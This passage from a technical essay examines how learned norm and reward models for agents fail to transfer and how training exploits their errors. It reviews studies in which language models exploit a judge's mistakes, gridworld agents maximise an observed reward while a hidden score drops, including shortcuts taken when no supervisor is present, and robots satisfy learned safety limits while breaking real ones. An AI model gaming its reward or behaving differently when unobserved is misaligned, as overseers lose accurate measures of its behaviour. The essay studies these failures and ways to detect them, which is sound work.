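The 100 mixed walks described earlier seem more informative, since the estimate of 2 came from their 24 crossings, but that estimate assumes that the people who crossed were weighing steps against flowers. If they were, the model predicts that about 67% of walkers will cross when the paved route takes 10 steps, which would mean the robot is doing what most people do. If they were just absent-minded, about 24% will cross, as before, which would mean the penalty is too small. Watching a few dozen people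 on the lengthened route would settle the question. Until someone has done this, designers should treat the penalty as tested only for detours of about three steps.

### Places or flowers

A norm model can attach its penalty to positions on a map or to features such as flowers. Both versions produce the same behaviour on the original street. Suppose the next street has the same routes, but its flower bed lies across the 7-step route and the 4-step route is clear.

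| Route on the new street | Total with a penalty on flowers | Total with a penalty on the old positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, no flowers | 6 | 2 |
| 7 steps, two flower-bed cells | −1 | 3 |

With the penalty on positions, the robot drives three extra steps and tramples the flowers. Training a new policy wouldn't help, because this route has the highest return under the learned reward.

A model that relies on features can also learn the wrong norm. If every recorded flower bed had a low stone border, the walks would fit a penalty on borders as well as they fit a penalty on flowers. Testers can check which penalty the model learned by giving it a bed without a border and a border without a bed. Some norms also apply only to a particular place. A neighbour's private path may look like any public one, so a model that ignores positions can't distinguish the two.

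Extending a learned norm to new states is often the hardest part, although *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that a learned reward probably just has to be extended to them. For example, the recorded walks don't show whether a chalk drawing is more like a flower bed or a stain on the pavement.

A few new demonstrations may be enough to fill such a gap. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a 9-by-9 grid and three simulated people, one who liked silver, one who liked gold and one who liked both. Their learner had 1,000 trajectories from each of two people and had to infer what the third wanted. With no trajectories from the third person, it failed when that person liked only one metal. With two trajectories, it found a nearly optimal policy in all five runs, because it assumed that people's rewards are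 similar unless the evidence shows otherwise. A learner that had only the third person's trajectories needed at least 50.

### Rewards that work for only one policy

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. When Peschl and colleagues trained new policies on MORAL's learned rewards, performance dropped. They published no figures for the drop, but took it as a sign that the rewards were entangled with the states the original imitating policy visited.

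This can happen because of how adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains its discriminator. Early in training, the imitating policy often drives over the flowers, so the discriminator's network, which later becomes the norm reward, learns a low score for doing so, perhaps −2 per cell. Once the policy avoids the bed, neither the demonstrations nor the policy's own steps include any flowers. The network keeps adjusting to other examples, and its score for flowers can drift because no examples correct it. If the score drifts to −0.1, the imitating policy still behaves well because it no longer goes near the bed. But a new policy starts by moving at random, soon reaches the bed, and learns that the short route is worth 5.8 and the paved route only 3.

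*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) identifies this forgetting as one of two reasons adversarially learned rewards generalise poorly. The other is reward shaping, which makes a reward depend on the dynamics of the training environment.

Gleave and Habryka saw a similar failure in a simulation where a car in a valley must reach a flag on one of two hills. Reaching the correct flag earns 100 points and reaching the wrong one loses 100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced nearly optimal results, but the published values are the best of five runs. They also report that training a new policy on the learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy trained alongside the reward did well. When the correct side varied between episodes, the method was unreliable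 even with 100 demonstrations. They suspect that it struggles when there is more than one good way to behave, which is the case on most streets.

Other studies had more success. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that learned rewards could train new policies without further demonstrations after the dynamics of the agent or its surroundings changed. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi and Yip, 2018) reports better transfer than earlier methods when the dynamics or structure of the environment changed.

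In such control tasks, the learned reward mostly describes the job, and any competent policy keeps producing examples of the job. The network can more easily forget a norm against something the policy soon stops doing. Designers should therefore train a new policy in the original world before they change anything. If that policy breaks the norm, the four transfer tests can't show whether a change caused the failure.

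### What one set of dynamics can reveal

Reward shaping is harmless on the street where the robot learned, but it can cause violations when the dynamics change. The shaped norm reward described earlier gives no penalty for stepping onto either flower-bed cell and a penalty of 4 for stepping off the second. Suppose the norm model stores these penalties by position and action, and a designer installs it in a legged robot whose stride covers two cells. This robot can tread on the first flower-bed cell and stride over the second. It receives no penalty under the shaped reward because it never steps off the second cell, whereas the original reward would have given it a penalty of 2.

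Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a learned reward remains valid under such changes. They assume that the learner knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Under the maximum-entropy model, this information determines the reward up to shaping. But if the demonstrator also obeys a limit it would otherwise exceed, the reward may not be determined even up to shaping.

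In the example, two actions are worth 0 and 2. Without the rule, the demonstrator would choose the better action 88% of the time, but the rule caps this at 75%. The demonstrator therefore chooses it exactly 75% of the time, and would do the same if it were worth 3 or 300. A learner that knows about the cap can infer only a minimum value for the better action, while one that ignores the cap infers that the two actions differ by 1.1, when they actually differ by 2.

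Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then prove that a learned reward produces the right behaviour after every small change in the dynamics and every change in the limits only if the learner recovers the true reward up to a constant. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, recordings from one set of dynamics are never enough to do this. They are enough if the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features and no combination of those features can reproduce shaping or the penalty for breaking a limit. For example, a reward that depends only on the number of flower-bed cells can't reproduce a penalty for stepping onto the pavement. To check this condition, though, designers need to know the dynamics and the limits.

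Even the leftover constant can change how a delivery robot behaves. The theorem assumes a process that never ends, so adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every policy's return equally. On a trip that ends at the door, the same addition would cancel the step penalty, and a detour of any length would no longer reduce the robot's return.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid with 36 cells, where the demonstrator obeyed limits on how often it entered two areas. They compared learners that were given the limits with learners that were not. Some learners could assign rewards only to the 20 cells on the edge, which satisfies the theory's condition, and others could assign them to all 36. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible value.

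| Learner | Shortfall with the limits in place | Shortfall after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 cells | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knows the limits, 36 cells | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Of the two learners that ignored the limits, the more flexible one did ten times better than the other in the original setting but twice as badly after the change. Its flexibility let it mistake the effect of the limits for a dislike of certain cells. A norm learner could make the same mistake if a bylaw keeps people off a road. It would infer that people object to using the road, and a robot following that norm would avoid similar roads in a town without the bylaw.

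Later results also show that one set of dynamics is usually not enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how people behave, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may have the wrong optimal policies under another. A similar result holds if the discount factor changes.

More positive results require either more varied evidence or a more restricted reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two demonstrators with the same reward can be enough for transfer to any dynamics if their own dynamics differ enough. One demonstrator may be enough when the dynamics change only slightly. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition on the dynamics under which an adversarially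 learned reward transfers everywhere, provided that the learned and true rewards both depend only on the state. To get demonstrations of the flower-bed norm under different dynamics, designers could record people on dry and icy pavements, or on foot and on bicycles.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the conditions under which it sees the next demonstrations. It first cycles through all the available conditions to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly picks the condition that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour in at least one condition.

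Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many conditions are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The proof assumes that the learner knows the relevant features and how randomly the demonstrator behaves. The more the demonstrator's behavior differs from this model, the larger the error. Villin and colleagues also note that demonstrations provide no information about states that nobody can reach under the recorded conditions.

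These theorems provide little information about the other two tests, because a new object may have no feature that describes it, and a new task reward may need a more precise penalty than the walks can provide.

### Moving a constraint to another task or robot

The experiments described earlier only partly support the claim in Liu and colleagues' survey that inferred constraints can generalise across environments. One of the constraints that Anwar and colleagues reused for different robots forbade too much. So did the constraint that Kim and colleagues learned from a single maze task, although training on ten tasks largely solved that problem.

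A transfer test should measure task return as well as norm violations, and compare the return with that of an agent trained under the true constraint. An unconstrained agent is a weaker comparison, since it may earn its reward by breaking the norm.

Some constraints should change with the conditions. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a highway. In good weather and slow, dense traffic, drivers accept small gaps, but in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic they need much larger ones. A minimum gap learned in a traffic jam would be dangerous on a wet, fast road, and a gap learned on that road could prevent a car from merging in a jam. The norm model needs speed, traffic and weather among its inputs, and demonstrations in which they vary. Testers also need to know how the correct gap changes, or the test will penalise a model for adapting.

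### Language models and unseen dilemmas

A language model can start with far more knowledge of norms than a grid-world agent. *MoralReason*, published in November 2025, tests whether reinforcement learning can get such a model to apply a moral theory to cases it wasn't trained on. The researchers started with the 680 ambiguous dilemmas in Scherrer and colleagues' survey, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma from three standpoints and chose an action from each standpoint. The three were utilitarianism, which is about doing the most good, deontology, which is about following one's duties, and virtue ethics, which is about acting as a good person would.

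The standpoints conflicted on 171 dilemmas. The researchers used 119 of these for training and 50 others for testing. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with one theory per copy. A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word associated with its theory, up to 2 points, so the right vocabulary couldn't make up for the wrong choice. The test prompts didn't mention any theory.

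| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian choices | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological choices | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. The researchers suggest that the model already leaned towards it.

The utilitarian result is strong evidence that the training affected more than the 119 practised dilemmas. But the scores may exaggerate the change. They come from softmax, a formula that converts the share of choices matching each theory into three numbers that add up to 1, so they are not percentages of correct choices. A temperature parameter controls how much softmax magnifies the differences between the shares. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a lead of about 40 percentage points over each of the other two theories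 is enough for a score of 0.964.

The researchers also reported each copy's best score on the test dilemmas during training. The deontological copy's score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then fell, so choosing the stopping point with separate dilemmas might have given a lower score.

The test dilemmas were new, but they came from the same collection, had the same two-option format and were labeled by the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. A copy could therefore do well by learning how Claude Sonnet 4 applies a theory, even if people would apply it differently. Claude Sonnet 4 also matched the first action with deontology about 75% of the time, so if the options always appear in the same order, a model that prefers the first one will appear to follow deontology. Testers could check for this by swapping the options. Dilemmas from another source, with more than two options and labels from people, would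 test transfer more thoroughly.

### Can a reinforcement learner state its norm?

Scheutz and Little (2025) argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has a more basic limitation, which is that agents learn behaviour that fits a norm without abstracting the norm itself. The agents therefore can't reason with the norm, trade it off against other norms or cite it to justify their actions. The delivery robot, for instance, has a penalty of 2 for flower-bed cells but no principle about other people's gardens from which to infer that it should also avoid vegetable patches.

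Scheutz and Little propose an agent that learns explicit rules from norm-following demonstrators. An action is obligatory in a state if every demonstrator takes it there, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if none do. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions. They report that it learned faster and committed no violations in a simulated supermarket.

On their own, these rules transfer poorly because each applies to a particular state during a particular task. After watching five people take the paving, the agent would also treat the paving as obligatory and the gravel as forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that what looks like an obligation may just be the best move.

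In a further step, the agent derives more general rules by finding states that all the demonstrations share and recording which facts changed between those states. Shoppers may take different routes to the baskets, but they all get a basket and later pay. The resulting rule, to get a basket and then pay, applies in a supermarket with any layout because it refers to features instead of positions. A penalty on flowers transfers for the same reason. But the agent can mistake a habit for a norm, as when all the shoppers happen to buy milk.

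Their claim about trade-offs is too strong. An agent that maximises a weighted sum does trade its norm against its task, and separate reward components show how much it gave up on each. The claim about justification is more convincing, at least for agents like the delivery robot. The agent Baum and colleagues designed stores the fact behind each duty, whereas a penalty of 2 has no reason attached.

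Language models are a partial counterexample. The trained copies in *MoralReason* wrote out their reasoning and, in new dilemmas, often made the choice their theory required. But a small model can hardly have learned utilitarianism from 119 dilemmas alone. The human writing it was pretrained on almost certainly covered the theory, and the rewards then made the model apply it more often. This is still useful to a designer, who needs an agent that applies the right principle, wherever it learned it. Scheutz and Little's objection remains strong for agents that start with no such knowledge.

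However, the written reasons may not determine the choice. *MoralReason* directly rewarded the use of a theory's vocabulary, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model could learn the style of moral argument without judging better. To check, researchers could edit a utilitarian model's reasoning partway through, for example by reversing which action harms more people, and let the model continue. If it still chooses the same action, the stated principle isn't guiding its choice.

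## Checking whether the task reward exploits errors in the norm model

In a new place, a norm model makes mistakes about whatever is unfamiliar. Training the agent creates a different problem, which can arise even on the street where people recorded their walks. The agent learns to do whatever raises its total reward, so training in effect searches for time-saving violations that the norm model fails to penalise.

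Suppose the delivery robot's norm model recognises flowers but not seedlings, so crossing a bed of seedlings has a norm return of 0 when it should be −4. With a norm weight of *w*, the short route is worth 6(1 − w) and the paved route 3(1 − w), so the robot takes the short route at every weight below 1. Increasing *w* therefore cannot make up for the missing penalty, though it could if the penalty were only too small.

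### How a 1% miss rate adds up

Suppose a norm model misses 1% of violations, each independently of the others. Suppose also that every violating plan earns more task reward than the best compliant plan, and that the penalty always outweighs this gain when the norm model detects the violation. If the robot picked one violating plan at random, there would be a 1% chance that the norm model missed it. But if the robot compares *n* such plans, a single miss is enough, and the chance of at least one is

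1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Profitable violating plans | Norm model misses 1% | Norm model misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

If the norm model's miss rate fell to a tenth, it would give the same protection when the robot had ten times as many plans to choose from, but no more than that. Testing the model on randomly chosen violations wouldn't reveal the danger, because it would detect 99% of them regardless of the number of plans available to the robot.

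Real errors are rarely independent. If the 1,000 plans fall into ten groups of 100, one for each kind of plant, and the norm model either detects or misses a whole group, the chance of at least one miss drops from over 99.99% to 9.6%. But each missed group lets through 100 plans, so the robot will probably find one of them sooner.

Trying fewer plans also lowers the risk. A robot that tries only 50 of the 1,000 independent plans has a 39% chance of finding a miss. But real agents don't try plans at random, so the risk also depends on how often the agent tries the violations that the norm model misses.

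Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether training exploits a judge's errors, using a small language model that answered maths questions. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct, not whether they followed social norms, and its verdict was the only reward. Before training, the researchers measured how often the first model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. For each kind, they multiplied the two rates together and then by 256, the number of answers in each training step. They call the result "exposure", the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

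For example, if a robot tries a shortcut on 2% of its trips and the norm model misses it half the time, the exposure is 2.56 per 256 trips. If the robot tries another shortcut only once in 1,000 trips but the norm model always misses it, the exposure is 0.26 per 256 trips.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, all on hard questions, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one to earn a reward. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard questions and the other in only one.

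Lyu and colleagues deliberately planted the worthless answers in the model's earlier training. When they didn't, the model hardly ever produced such answers, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. This is somewhat reassuring about errors an agent rarely encounters, but low exposure at the start doesn't guarantee safety. In three additional runs, the model later switched from the first kind of answer it had exploited to one with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46.

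### When the score and the behaviour part ways

Early studies found agents exploiting errors in a single learned reward, with no separate norm model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a reward model learned from people's demonstrations and comparisons, and reported cases of agents exploiting the model's errors.

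Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the training data for other reward models. As optimisation against a learned reward model became stronger, the gap between that model's score and the gold-standard score grew predictably. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way.

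Selecting more strongly for a flawed score doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that stronger selection can produce steady improvement, immediate decline or several patterns in between. The paper also gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. A constant error is more dangerous when the norm is a limit, though, because underestimating every cost loosens the limit.

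*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a recent example of decline in a language model that was trained on medical questions, with a reward based on written criteria, and tested on a different set of questions. The independent test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

### An incomplete reward in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) reports results from text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017. In several of these worlds, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The study has no norm model, so it tests an incomplete reward rather than errors in a learned norm.

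In one world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts the shortcut as a violation. GPT-5-mini, with no training in this world, averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. But the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so the model may not have known what the designers wanted. In another world, where the agent should complete laps of a track, telling a Qwen3 model the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96.

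The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored low on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no gap comparable to the one after training. On the track, the 7-billion and 14-billion models learned to move back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near zero out of a maximum of about 50. In the supervisor world, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score.

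The researchers attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. The models quickly found a rewarding shortcut and never tried the intended route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and neither more detailed feedback on individual steps nor a bonus for randomness solved the problem. The study shows how easily models find an obvious omission during training, but not whether they would find rare errors in an otherwise good norm model.

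### Success and violations can rise together

A learned reward can miss certain errors even when it looks accurate and the agent is improving at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a model called Robometer scoring the camera images. The score measured task success rather than compliance with a norm, but opening the wrong drawer resembles a norm violation that the reward fails to penalise.

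| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

These are percentage-point changes over five training runs per reward. The effect carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's score and 10.0% after training on true completion.

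Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time overall. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures in the test were obvious.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy:

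new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of that penalty. At first, the arm succeeded in 17% of trials, opened the wrong drawer in 14% and failed in other ways in the rest. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer trials and about 0.18 for other failures. If every trial had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer trials to 23%. The actual figures after training were 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer trials became more common despite scoring lower than successes on average, because they mostly replaced the low-scoring failures.

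### Tests with a learned safety model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) comes closer to testing a norm model. Its simulated robots had a known task reward and a limit on a safety cost. A model had to learn that cost from comparisons of trajectories and from labels marking them as safe or unsafe. The table gives task return first and true safety cost second, averaged over five runs.

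| Task and cost limit | True cost known | Standard comparison model | Li and colleagues' model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push an object (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
| Reach buttons (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

With the standard model, the robots met the learned limit but exceeded the real one on all three tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the Bradley-Terry model learns costs. A collision often leads to further collisions, so a few trips have extremely high costs. The model ranks trips correctly but underestimates the cost of the worst ones. For example, if nine trips cost 10 each and a tenth costs 150, the average is 24, above a limit of 20. If the model estimates the tenth trip at 60, the estimated average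 is only 15.

Their own model reduces this bias by pushing the estimated costs of unsafe trips further above the limit. RLSF, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), tends to make the opposite error of overestimating costs. Its robots stayed well below the limits but did little useful work.

These results directly show a policy satisfying a learned constraint while breaking the true one. They don't show that the robots sought out trajectories where the model was wrong, because an overly loose limit would have a similar effect on any agent that pursues task reward.

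Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, isolate the effect of search by using a system that involves no further training. It generates up to 256 answers, discards those that a safety classifier rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. Their theory uses the same arithmetic as above. If each answer has a 1% chance of being an unsafe one that passes the classifier and outscores every possible safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time when it generates 100 answers and 99% of the time when it generates 500.

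In practice the effect was smaller. On 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, but the same answers and safety classifier, the share fell to 6.8%. Under the first reward model, it rose because unsafe answers outscored safe ones more often, not because safe answers were scarce. More search therefore does harm only if the reward favours the violations that the classifier misses. A task reward often favours them, because breaking a norm tends to save time. A second classifier made the final safety judgements, so its errors also affect these figures.

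A full test of a norm critic would train an agent on a fixed task reward and the critic's score, raise the task reward's weight in stages, and have people judge the behaviour. None of these studies does all three. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model against a moral grader and checked the result independently, but the grader's score was the only reward.

### Finding out during training

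Before training, designers can check whether the reward model scores violations higher, on average, than the behaviour they might replace. Luo and colleagues did this by running the initial policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing the two averages. In all nine studies, the comparison correctly predicted whether violations would become more common, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. The check needed 120 to 512 trials, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

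When a robot has two rewards, the comparison should use their weighted total. This comparison predicts only how behaviour will change at first. If the robot initially gets lost on most trips, crossing a flower bed may score above average even when correctly penalised, and become more common until the robot learns the paved route.

During training, designers should plot the norm score against independent judgements of the same trips by people who can't see the score. If the norm model flags 1% of trips and people object to 9%, the agent is probably benefiting from the model's errors. The sample has to be large enough to include rare violations. If 1% of trips break the norm, a random sample of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no violations, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

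A language model's judgment is a weaker substitute for human judgment, since the model may share the norm model's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a measure of agreement with reference explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system copied their wording, while its precision at finding defects did not improve.

Comparing agents at equal task return separates norm errors from differences in competence, since an agent that gets little done also breaks few norms. In Li and colleagues' button task, robots trained on the standard comparison model had almost the same return as robots trained on the true cost (9.01 and 8.96), but a 33% higher safety cost. In real settings nobody knows the true cost, so designers could instead compare agents trained with different norm models and have people count the violations.

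Designers can also raise the task reward on purpose, in a simulator, and retrain the agent. More violations alone don't prove that the agent is exploiting errors, because a higher task weight also weakens a correct norm reward, as with the vases that MORAL's agents broke. It helps to look at both measures:

| Norm score as task reward rises | Violations that people see | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
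| Gets worse | Increase | The norm penalty is too small for the new task reward |
| Stays the same | Increase | The agent is exploiting violations that the norm model misses |
| Gets worse | Stay the same | The norm model penalises harmless actions |

Random samples may miss the trips that matter most, so people should also inspect trips with a high task return and a norm score just inside the acceptable range. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason to look at middling scores. Training can stall near a bad output with a middling score, even if another output scores higher.

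However, a norm model that doesn't recognise seedlings will give a perfect score to a robot that crosses them. People should also review some high-return trips with excellent norm scores. If designers know the highest return possible without a violation, any higher return proves that a violation occurred. In Pac-Man, any score above 1,370 would mean that the agent had eaten a ghost, even if the norm model detected no violation.

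### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to retrain the norm model on the agent's own behaviour, with new labels from people. Li and colleagues compared a cost model trained only on earlier data with one that they also updated during training. On the goal task, updating lowered the true cost from 22.70 to 18.50, below the limit of 20, and the task return from 24.79 to 23.41. On the pushing task, it lowered the cost from 37.48 to 34.86, just below the limit of 35, and the return by 15%.

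People have to keep labelling because one round may not be enough. A norm model that misses 1% of violating plans will miss about ten in 1,000, so correcting the one the agent found leaves about nine. If the misses have a common cause, such as seedlings, a few labels may correct them all. Designers should keep old examples of violations in the training data, because Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier probably got worse after punishment made violations rare. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model with internal information from the policy as it changes. One of its examples is a reward model that wrongly learned to favour apologies.

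Another option is to train several norm models and penalise actions on which they disagree. If three models each miss 1% of violations independently, all three will miss the same violation one time in a million, and the chance of at least one shared miss among 1,000 violating plans is 0.1%. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If all three miss the same 0.2% of violations, that chance rises to 86%. Using several models also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, at least one of three independent models will flag 14% of them.

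The overview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends groups of reward models as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. According to the title of a study cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), these groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is consistent with the arithmetic. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) applies similar caution to errors in an agent's model of its environment. It raises the predicted safety cost where that model is uncertain and adjusts the increase using the true cost. Its agents committed fewer violations than agents trained with earlier methods, but a designer with only a learned norm has no true cost for this adjustment.

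Keeping the agent close to demonstrated behaviour limits how far it can go to find errors in the norm model. How well this works depends on the starting point, though, and the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a Kullback–Leibler penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score at a given distance from the initial policy. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

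Wachi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let κ be the share of violations among the reference behaviour that passes the safety model. Let *C* be the average factor by which the new policy raises the probability of its own choices compared with that reference. The new share of violations can't exceed

κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ at 1% and *C* at 2, the limit is about 11%, however many plans the agent considers. This is much better than near-certain failure, but still allows eleven times as many violations as the reference. The method based on this principle also did slightly worse than unrestricted selection under the second reward model, with 8.7% unsafe answers compared with 6.8%, because the restriction limited the influence of a reward that happened to favour safe answers.

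Capping the task reward removes the extra gain from a violation. If designers cap the robot's task return at 3, crossing the seedlings is worth no more than taking the paving, and a small bonus for routes that people use would decide between them. But designers have to know the best compliant return on each street, and the robot has no reason to improve on it. If the town opened a harmless 5-step path, the robot would gain nothing by using it. Wachi and colleagues cap extreme reward scores as part of their method, but the results here come from the cap and the other restriction together, so they don't show the effect of the cap alone.

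Stopping early uses the least computing time, but it requires an independent measure of when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout*, stopping near step 240 would have preserved the best independent score, but nothing in the training score indicated a problem. Early stopping also works only if behaviour improves before it deteriorates. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures and successes were both already increasing at the first checkpoint, so stopping sooner would have reduced both.
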